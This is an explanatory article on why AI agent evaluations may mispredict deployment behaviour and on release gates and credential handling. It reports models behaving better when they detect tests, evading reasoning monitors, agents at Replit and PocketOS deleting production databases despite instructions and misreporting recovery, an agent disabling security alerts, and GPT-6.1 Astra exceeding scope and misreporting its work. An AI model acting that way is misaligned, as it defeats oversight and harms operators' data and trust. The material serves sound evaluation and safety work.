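To correct the trial result, the retailer needs the failure rate for each kind of task and the share of each kind in production. It could estimate the shares by reading a random sample of last year's tickets and counting those that nobody could have completed as written. To estimate the failure rates, it needs enough trials of each kind. The 10,000 trial tasks included only 100 impossible ones, and 20 failures in 100 are consistent with a true rate from about 13% to 29%. Even if the retailer knows the shares exactly, its estimate of the production failure rate therefore ranges from about 0.8%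 to 1.5%. With 1,000 impossible tasks, the range would shrink to roughly 1.0% to 1.2%, so adding impossible tasks would help more than adding thousands of ordinary ones.

The failure rates from Anthropic's incident replications can't be corrected in this way, because nobody knows how often each kind of task comes up in real use. The problem is worse when a test leaves out a kind of task, because then there is no failure rate to reweight. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signs of being real. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made it less certain.

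Some situations are hard to anticipate. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an agent inside OpenAI that turned off security alerts. A user had told it not to send Slack messages, and the agent thought this included the monitoring system's notifications.

### Better or worse behaviour under test

Reweighting also assumes that the agent fails equally often on the same kind of task in both places. If it doesn't, the total error has two parts:

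$$F^{\text{prod}} - F^{\text{test}} = \sum_k \left(w_k^{\text{prod}} - w_k^{\text{test}}\right) f_k^{\text{test}} + \sum_k w_k^{\text{prod}} \left(f_k^{\text{prod}} - f_k^{\text{test}}\right).$$

The sum over differences in $w$ is the error from the task mix, and the sum over differences in $f$ is the error from changed behaviour. The two can partly cancel. Suppose the agent overstepped on 20% of impossible tasks in the trial, for an overall rate of 0.3%. If it did so because it treated the simulation as harmless, and it oversteps on only 10% of impossible tasks in production, the mix adds 0.8 percentage points and the change in behaviour subtracts 0.5, giving a production rate of about 0.6%. If it was instead being careful in the trial and oversteps on 40% of impossible tasks in production, the production rate is 2.1%.

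Recent evidence suggests that tests can mispredict behaviour in deployment in both directions. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with a flawed scoring system, which suggests that a set of honeypots would make it look more honest than it is. The work took a couple of days and the comparison covers one environment, so peralice calls it very tentative.

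In a study published on 3 November 2026 and summarised by Infobae, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen ran six models through a test of whether a model respects warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

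A model's guess about what the test measured seemed to matter more than whether it noticed a test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that they were supposed to resist prompt injection, probably because they mistook the genuine warning for a planted instruction. The models made these guesses themselves, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. The matching of test cases to real ones was also approximate, so some of the gap could come from the mix of tasks.

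*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which stated awareness of a test had little effect on the behaviour of reasoning models. If awareness improves behaviour in some tests and worsens it in others, the average effect could be close to zero even though the effect in any particular test is large. This may help reconcile some conflicting results.

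### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham and colleagues built the first systematic benchmark of this kind in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored nine models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents.

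Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, updated the method with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. They ask several questions about each transcript, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone in the real world. With $v_k = 1$ if answer $k$ points to a test and 0 if it doesn't, the transcript's score is

$$P(\text{eval}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k,$$

so four such answers out of five give 0.8. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored highest in its family.

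Measured differences between models can come partly from the method of measurement. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in scores for real conversations came from which model had written the replies, because every judge rated Claude's as more natural. Questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another, and using a fixed set lowered the measured AUROC by up to 0.08. Asking a model whether it is being tested also suggests the possibility to it, so Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on what it would notice unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

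Reading a model's stated reasoning avoids suggesting to the model that it is being tested, but gives only a lower bound on how often it notices a test, because it may notice without saying so. A second model usually does the reading, and its instructions affect the count. The rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts even hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" and comments about being in a sandbox. A stricter rubric would give a lower rate on the same transcripts.

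The best-known early figures on models' awareness of being tested come from a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In one large training run, stated awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about the study. Some training meant to make models more honest at least doubled stated awareness. OpenAI reported that such training cut covert actions in its o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but warned that growing awareness might confound the result.

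A doubling of stated awareness would explain little of that fall by itself. If awareness rose from 20% to 40% of runs and the model never misbehaved when aware, covert actions would fall by only a quarter. Awareness could explain the whole fall only if the model were aware in nearly every run and usually didn't say so. The study's monitoring couldn't rule that out, since it relied on stated reasoning.

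*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) reports a very large gap between asking and reading. The researchers applied three measures to GPT-5.2. One counts metagaming, a term that Schoen and Nitishinskaya use in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) for reasoning about how somebody will score or oversee the model.

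| Source of transcripts | Called a test when asked | States that it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on a score | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

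On SWE-Bench, the model never said it was in an alignment test, which is correct because SWE-Bench measures coding ability. But when asked, it always recognised the transcripts as tests, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out the model informally or asking for help with schoolwork.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A linear probe uses a learned weighted sum of these numbers to predict whether the text comes from a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. A probe can detect awareness that a model never mentions. However, it shows only that the activations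 contain this information, and it might be detecting the formatting of exam questions rather than anything that affects the model's decisions.

Anthropic now tries to connect a model's internal awareness of being tested to its behaviour. An investigator model with tools for reading activations reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link awareness of a test to a specific choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) takes these figures from Mythos 5.2's system card, the report published with its release, and objects that the card barely estimates how the behaviour changed. The objection is fair, because the 43% figure doesn't show whether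 to expect better or worse behaviour in production.

Other recent system cards mostly point to models' growing awareness of being tested. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 stated this awareness significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. If that continues, counts based on stated reasoning will miss a growing number of cases. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* reports that two of Anthropic's measures gave conflicting results on whether awareness had risen in that model.

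### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce both kinds of error by testing an unreleased model on a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model then counted the misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the rate after release. Once the model was released, they applied the same grader to real traffic and compared the two rates. Because the sample was random, it had about the same mix of situations as recent use, so they did not have to list the kinds of task or estimate their shares.

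The replay study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual tests, made from real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, did so in 7 of 13. Selecting difficult prompts had made the mix unrepresentative, even though the prompts were real. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the result suggests that realistic tasks are much less useful for predicting behaviour when their proportions are unrealistic.

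The replay forecasts had more difficulty beating the assumption that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, they were closer to the deployment rate for 11 of 20 types of misbehaviour, but they weren't better on average by the measure that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. Their largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. If the software had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

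Replay is also likely to miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Replay also can't show how people will use a new ability, because the old conversations took place without it.

Because of privacy rules, Williams and colleagues removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They left out business accounts and traffic from other companies' software, so the forecast may not apply to an agent at a company like the retailer. Outside evaluators usually can't get such data. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

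The retailer could replay its own old tickets. It would have to remove customers' names and addresses first, and it should use the same replacements in the tickets and the database. If a customer has a different name in each, the agent has a clue that the data are artificial.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, but a developer can't let an unreleased agent act on live systems to get realistic results. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the results instead, and tested this with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services.

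A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared two endings to the same run, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Without the extra material, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the rate was 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

That result is good, but it comes from one judge, GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues had improved the simulator over eight rounds against judges of the same kind, and a newer model may notice what GPT-5.4 missed. According to Infobae, OpenAI has since warned that an environment that convinces one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The realism test therefore needs repeating with each new model. Even a replay based on real conversations can look artificial if the simulated tools contradict each other, for example if a simulator reports that it deleted a file and then lists the file two calls later.

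The original run is also a less useful guide when the new agent takes a different path from the old one, which is when the new agent is most likely to do something new. The method is expensive too, because the simulator has to answer every tool call and a typical run can involve hundreds. It also needs the complete code as it was at the time of the original run. OpenAI had this for some of its employees' work, but customers might refuse to hand over theirs.

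### Realism scoring in Petri

Testers have to invent situations that are too rare or dangerous to find in old records. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates this with an auditor like the one in the company's incident replications. The auditor works from a short description of a scenario, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that the results will seem more neutral.

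Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's messages before the tested model sees it and has the auditor rewrite any that seem implausible. Anthropic also revised the scenarios, such as by adding specific names and places. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%, which would lower a rate of 20% of transcripts to about 10.5%. The classifier alone reduced it by 37.2%, and the revised scenarios alone by 21.7%. Anthropic had no firm evidence of how the changes affected awareness that models don't state.

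The classifier works best on careless details, such as inconsistent tool results. It can't remove clues that are part of the scenario itself. For example, a test of whether an agent will misuse unusual powers has to give it those powers, and the agent may find that suspicious. When Anthropic made scenarios more realistic by surrounding an opportunity to misbehave with mundane material, some models missed the opportunity, so a lower rate of misbehaviour doesn't show that the models noticed it and declined.

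Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured realism more directly in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They showed the tested model an audit transcript and a real one and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the model picked the audit, so 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

Their main method, critique refinement, uses more computing time on each of the auditor's moves. The auditor drafts four versions, a copy of the tested model criticises each one, and the auditor revises it twice. The copy then picks the most realistic version in a knockout contest. For coding agents, they also tried DISH, which runs the tested model inside a real harness.

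| Model | Petri | With critique refinement | Petri, coding only | With DISH, coding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Critique refinement helped every model, but even the best audits were easy to distinguish from real use. Critique refinement cost about as much as running an ordinary auditor for 235 turns instead of 30. Longer audits at the same cost revealed more misbehaviour, but in less realistic conversations. Ahlqvist and colleagues prefer longer audits for finding as much misbehaviour as possible in current models, and critique refinement when a model may be gaming the test.

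The more realistic audits also tested different things. GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when a scenario combined documented wrongdoing with a blunt order to keep quiet. The refined audits dropped that combination, and its score for concerning behaviour fell. Sonnet 4.6 refused when the old audits stated the harm openly, but more often went along when the new ones hid it in routine work. Both changes could come from the new mix of situations, so they don't show the effect of awareness of being tested alone. The scenarios also drifted further from their original purpose with GPT-5.5, because its criticism mentioned the audit's specific goal only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

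*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a generator whose individual messages were hard to tell from real ones. Giving it to Petri's auditor didn't make whole audits more convincing, because the harmful scenarios and the odd way the conversations developed still stood out.

### Matching the harness and permissions

An ordinary Petri auditor invents the system prompt and tools, and an experienced coding agent may recognise them as wrong. In DISH, the model runs inside a coding harness (Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI) with the prompt and tools that real users get. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, the harness runs in a sandbox. Combining DISH with critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every model in the coding tests, but the rate stayed below 50%. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, a summary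 of the same work, adds that DISH had almost no effect on models' stated awareness of being tested. One reason may be that the auditor still writes the user's messages and the tool results.

Another reason to match permissions is that different permissions change what the trial measures. If the trial agent can delete any column and the production agent needs approval, the trial measures how often the agent tries to delete the wrong column, not how often it would succeed in production. Suppose it tries in 1.1% of tasks and the production gateway misses 5% of those attempts. The agent would then delete the wrong column in about 0.06% of tasks, assuming it gives up after a refusal. A trial without the gateway can't test that assumption. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports agent tests run without the company's production safeguards. Such tests help show what the model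 itself tends to do, but in a different deployment context from the one customers get.

The retailer could run its trial twice, once without the gateway to learn how often the agent attempts something forbidden, and once with it to learn how the agent reacts to a refusal. The trial with the gateway should use credentials that have the same scope as in production but are issued only for the test copy.

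### Altering internal activations

Instead of making a test more convincing, researchers can try to make the model less suspicious. This is called activation steering. They record a model's activations on texts that look like tests and on texts that look like real use, and take the difference between the averages. They then subtract some multiple of this difference while the model works:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{test}} - \bar h_{\text{real}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v.$$

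Here $h$ stands for the activations at one layer, $\bar h$ for their average, and $\alpha$ for the strength of the change. If $v$ represents the idea of being tested, the model should now act more as it would in deployment.

Hua and colleagues tested steering in 2025 on a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that, with steering, the model behaved in tests as it did with real users. This is a strong check on the method because Hua and colleagues had created the difference themselves and so knew the correct result, which nobody knows for an ordinary model.

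In its own assessments, Anthropic has used steering to suppress models' awareness of being tested. This modestly increased some forms of misbehaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. It made Claude Mythos Preview more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's card. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. Ordinary tests therefore probably made these Claude models look somewhat safer than they were. This may not be true of other developers' models, since *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* cites two studies in which lower awareness went with less concerning behaviour.

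Steering can change more than the model's awareness of being tested. Texts that look like tests often contain harmful requests, so $v$ may partly represent harm, and subtracting it could also make the model more willing to help with misuse by weakening its caution. A comparison with a random change of the same size would show whether any disturbance has this effect, but it wouldn't separate awareness from caution. To separate them, researchers could use harmful requests in both sets of texts, so that the sets differ mainly in whether they look like a test.

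The retailer can't steer a model it rents, because it has no access to the activations. It could ask the developer for results on tasks like its own, with and without steering. If the agent exceeds its permissions in 0.3% of ordinary trials and 2% of steered ones, the retailer should plan its safeguards for the higher figure.

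## Granting production permissions after an evaluation

A release gate is the set of checks an agent must pass before it receives production permissions. After its trials, the retailer has a failure rate, a list of things that went wrong, and an agent that still holds its test credentials. Someone now has to decide what the agent may do to real orders, and can grant only some permissions. For example, the head of operations might let the agent add columns but not delete them.

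### Listing the differences

At the gate, the retailer first lists every difference between test and production. For each difference, it marks which evidence still applies, following Shajari's rule that genuine evidence counts only while its assumptions hold.

| Difference | In the trials | In production | Evidence that still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt and tools | Digest on file | Same digest | All trial results, as far as this row goes |
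| Orders table | Full-size copy with light traffic | Heavy traffic | The change works, but it may block the table for longer |
| Gateway | Off in one trial, on in the other | On | Only the second trial, for how the agent reacts to a refusal |
| Provider's misuse filters | Off for the break-in test | On | What the model can do, but not what the filters would stop |
| Approvals | A script answers at once | A person may take an hour | None about how the agent acts while it waits |
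| Memory | Notes from weeks of trials | Empty | Only trials that began with an empty memory |
| Other programs | None | Billing and delivery read the table | None about errors in those programs |
| Recovery | Restore the copy in minutes | Restore a backup and re-enter later orders | None |

If no evidence applies, the retailer can run another test, withhold the affected permissions, or have the head of operations accept the risk. The developer who wants the release shouldn't write the list alone, because the operations team is more likely to know which programs read the table.

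If a safeguard that testers switched off stays off in production by mistake, the agent runs with less protection than anyone approved. Anthropic is building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It is also a mistake to turn on a safeguard for the first time in production, where it might block a harmless command halfway through a change. The retailer should therefore run some complete tasks with every production safeguard on before the release.

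### Replacing the credentials

The retailer then replaces everything that gave the agent access during the trials.

1. It revokes every test credential, including tokens that can renew other tokens and any password in the agent's notes.
2. It tries each old credential in both environments and confirms that both refuse it.
3. It creates a new production identity for the agent, with its own name and key.
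4. It issues short-lived tokens to that identity, with the production database as their only audience.
5. It starts the agent from the approved manifest with an empty memory.

Creating a new production identity for the agent takes longer than adding production rights to its test account, but it prevents any forgotten copy of the test key, perhaps in a transcript or on a tester's laptop, from becoming a production key. It also keeps test and production activity separate in the logs. Revoking the old credentials first reveals any other process that relied on them, such as a nightly job, before real orders depend on that process.

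The retailer should also check which database the agent is connected to, since settings can be misleading. On the app-building platform Replit, the agent's sessions and the published app both use a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, but its value differs between them. According to Replit's documentation, another setting may read "production" in a workspace that uses the development database, because that setting describes Replit's own platform. A safer check is to read an identifying entry that the operations team has placed in each database.

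### Widening permissions in stages

In shadow operation, the agent receives real requests and proposes commands, but the harness records the commands without running them. Staff can compare the proposals with what the database team did. The retailer might start with shadow operation and widen the agent's permissions as follows.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What allows the next stage | What narrows its permissions |
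|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Propose commands that nobody runs | 300 reviewed proposals, all within scope | An attempt to get around the block ends the trial |
| Read-only | Read order data without customer names | Two weeks without an unexplained query | A query unrelated to the task returns it to shadow |
| Approved changes | Run one command after a person approves that exact command | 50 correct changes and a successful restore | A wrong change or failed backup returns it to read-only |
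| Unattended additions | Add columns and copy data into them | None, since deletions always need approval | A model update or failed backup returns it to approved changes |

The thresholds are illustrative. Shadow operation uses the real mix of requests, but it tests the agent's first command better than its tenth, because the first command isn't carried out and the agent has no real result to respond to. Read-only access is also risky, because the agent may leak what it reads or follow an instruction that someone planted in an order comment.

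Evidence about one kind of action doesn't justify granting permission for another. Ten thousand correct reads show little about whether the agent will delete the right column. In an opinion column for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, who runs the security company Pillar Security, argues that before an organisation gives an agent more autonomy, it should also require evidence that its controls detect and stop attempted violations and that its shutdown and credential-revocation procedures work. The retailer could revoke the agent's token without warning during each stage and time how long the agent can keep working.

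The rules for narrowing permissions need to be written before the first stage, because during a sale the team that relies on the agent will have good reasons to ignore a single odd query. The rules also have to change what the gateway accepts. If a backup fails, for example, the gateway should immediately start refusing unattended changes and allow them again only after somebody has tested the new backup.

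### The Replit database

An incident in July 2025 shows what can happen when an organisation has no such boundary. SaaStr, a community for software founders, reported that Replit's agent deleted its project's production database after nine days of work on an app. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

The agent was doing development work, but Replit used a single database for development and live data, which the SaaStr team hadn't realised. NDTV quotes a 20 July post in which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible."

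SaaStr's deployment lacked the gate step of moving to separate production credentials. The database became a production database when SaaStr put data the company depended on into it, but nothing marked the change, and the agent kept its development access. An empty query result is often harmless in development, where rebuilding the tables may be a normal response. SaaStr writes that the agent ran its destructive commands after seeing empty results.

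SaaStr had tried to narrow the agent's permissions by declaring a code freeze. It warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but the agent kept making changes. The freeze existed only in the instructions, so the agent still had the same access to the database.

The agent also told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that he couldn't roll back the deletion, but Fortune (2025) reports that he then recovered the data himself. The Stack was sceptical of the affair, partly because Lemkin had believed the agent even though Replit offered a one-click restore. That criticism is fair with regard to the size of the loss. A practice restore before the project held valuable data would have shown Lemkin that the feature worked.

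Replit responded by automatically separating the development and production databases and restricting the agent to the development database by default. It also began work on a planning mode, in which the agent discusses changes without making them. SaaStr expected the separation to prevent a repeat of the deletion, but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Whoever publishes an app still has to decide which database changes may pass from development to production.

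### When a production agent enters a test

Moving an agent from production to testing is easier to overlook because a test sounds safe. Suppose the retailer copies its production agent, with all its files, into the test environment to try a new prompt. The copy still has the production key. Testers then give the agent impossible tasks, plant hostile instructions and switch off safeguards, which is reasonable only if the agent can't reach real orders.

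The retailer should build the test agent from the manifest instead of copying a running machine, and give it a test identity. It should search every file the agent can read for live credentials, including files unrelated to the test, and block the network route to production in case the search misses one. If it moves the production agent into the test instead, it should first revoke the agent's production tokens and cancel its pending approvals. The agent should then pass through the gate again before it returns to production, because it may have saved notes or changed its behavior during the test.

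PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database on 24 April 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Railway API*) because an AI agent had access to a live credential. Crane, the founder, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy for trying out changes. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it decided to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found a Railway token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume, which held the production data.

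PocketOS had created the token to add and remove website domains. Crane writes that nothing had warned the company that the same token could delete data, and that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes instead that Railway already offered tokens for a single project or environment, but that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

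The disagreement matters less for the gate than it did for the two companies. A token for the staging environment alone would have protected the production volume. But none of the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to one kind of operation, so Crane seems to have been right that PocketOS couldn't create a token only for domain changes. Either way, the missing step was to remove live credentials from everything the agent could read before it began work in staging.

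The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An explanation written after the event is weak evidence of what caused it, but the guess is a plausible cause. The agent ran the deletion even though Cursor's instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless a user asked.

Nobody had tested recovery either. Crane first believed that the deletion had destroyed the recent backups, and restored a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reports. At the time, users could undo a deletion made on Railway's website within 48 hours, but a deletion made through its programming interface took effect immediately. A team that had practised undoing a deletion on the website would have wrongly concluded that it could also undo one made by the agent, which used the programming interface. Railway has since extended the 48-hour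 delay to the programming interface.

### How much a clean record proves

Even a perfect trial leaves room for many failures. Suppose the agent completes $n$ trial tasks without once exceeding its permissions. If the runs are independent, Zhou's formula for detecting a substituted model also gives a 95% upper bound on the agent's true failure rate $p$:

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

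The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is about 2.996.

With 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the agent then handles 10,000 tasks a day, the record is compatible with 100 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 runs can't show that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the retailer would need 30,000 clean runs. For one failure a year, it would need about 11 million.

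A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. If the team fixes the cause, it has changed the agent and should start counting again. Repeating trials until one has no failures also weakens the result. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% passes a 300-run trial about 5% of the time. If the team tries ten versions of the prompt, each with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

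The bound accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that production has the same mix of tasks as the evaluation, which the previous section showed may be false, and that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. It also assumes that the agent stays the same, so a model update or a new note in its memory can make the record irrelevant.

Failures may not be independent of one another, either in the trial or in production. If the 300 runs consist of 30 scenarios, each run ten times, and the scenario decides whether the agent fails, the retailer has only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to nearly 10%. In production, one planted instruction might affect hundreds of tasks in an afternoon. An average of 100 failures a day could therefore mean several weeks with few failures, followed by thousands at once.

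The formula also assumes that the grader notices every failure. If it catches a share $d$ of them, the bound becomes roughly

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{dn},$$

so a grader that misses half the failures doubles the bound to 2%. A move to production can reduce $d$ to zero for some kinds of failure. For example, no grader can see on an idle copy that a command would keep customers from placing orders for ten minutes.

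Shadow operation removes some of these doubts because its tasks are real, and at 10,000 tasks a day the sample grows quickly. Rare actions still produce too few examples. If the retailer deletes five columns a month, collecting 300 deletions would take five years. For such actions, the gate has to rely mainly on approval of the exact command and a backup that somebody has recently restored.

### A release that OpenAI refused

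A gate must also be able to block a release that people have been counting on. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but cancelled the release in late September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for scope and authorization (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint adds that a different model got around network restrictions during training on 20 September, so the decision to pause the release rested on Astra's behavior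 in its own tests.

The same model had improved at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. A missing permission is also an obstacle, so an agent that has learned to persist may try to get past it. The new model would have scored higher than the old one if the gate had counted only completed tasks.

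OpenAI had described the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. A customer who assumed the next release would improve on this again would have been wrong. The retailer shouldn't give a new model the old one's permissions just because it has a higher version number or better benchmark scores.

Jain's reported remarks include no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The release shows that OpenAI judged this version acceptable for its customers in general, but the retailer still has to test whether the model stays within scope in the orders database.

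OpenAI chose a partial grant for GPT-6 Astra. It planned to release the model but limit the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This works when the dangerous ability is separate from the model's other abilities. It is harder when the danger is a tendency to exceed permissions, because that could show up in almost any task.

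### Substantial modification in EU law

The European Union's AI Act has a rule for when a change requires a new assessment of a system it classes as high-risk, such as one that screens job applicants. Before such a system goes on the market or into use, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.

A substantial modification is a later change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. It requires a new conformity assessment. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system can take on the provider's duties.

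The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The retailer's agent probably wouldn't be high-risk, since it only changes database columns. If the retailer began using it to rank job applicants, the new purpose could bring it under these rules. The legal test is also narrower than a release gate, because it covers only changes to the system or its purpose. The start of a sale wouldn't normally count, even if a tenfold increase in orders made the agent's lock test irrelevant.

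Under the Act, if a high-risk system keeps learning, changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The retailer could use the same approach at the gate by stating that its evidence covers a table of up to 50 million rows, or spelling corrections in the prompt. Changes within those limits wouldn't need another decision, but the retailer would have to test near the limits to justify them.

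### Repeating the gate after updates

If the provider updates the model every two weeks and each full gate takes 20 hours of staff time, repeating the gate for every update takes 520 hours a year for one agent. The staff would probably start skipping steps. Delaying an update is also risky, because it may correct a dangerous behavior that will continue in the old model until the retailer approves the new one.

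The retailer can avoid much of this work by repeating only the checks whose results a change could affect. In the same column, Karliner recommends repeating the relevant tests when models, tools, integrations or permissions materially change.

| Change | Checks to repeat | Checks that usually still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall rule | Network and credential probes | Trials of the agent's behaviour |
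| Tool description | Trials of tasks that may use the tool | Restore test |
| Backup system | Restore test and the failure alarm | Trials of the agent's behaviour |
| Model version | All behaviour trials, shadow operation, and attempts to get past the gateway | Restore test and token audience |

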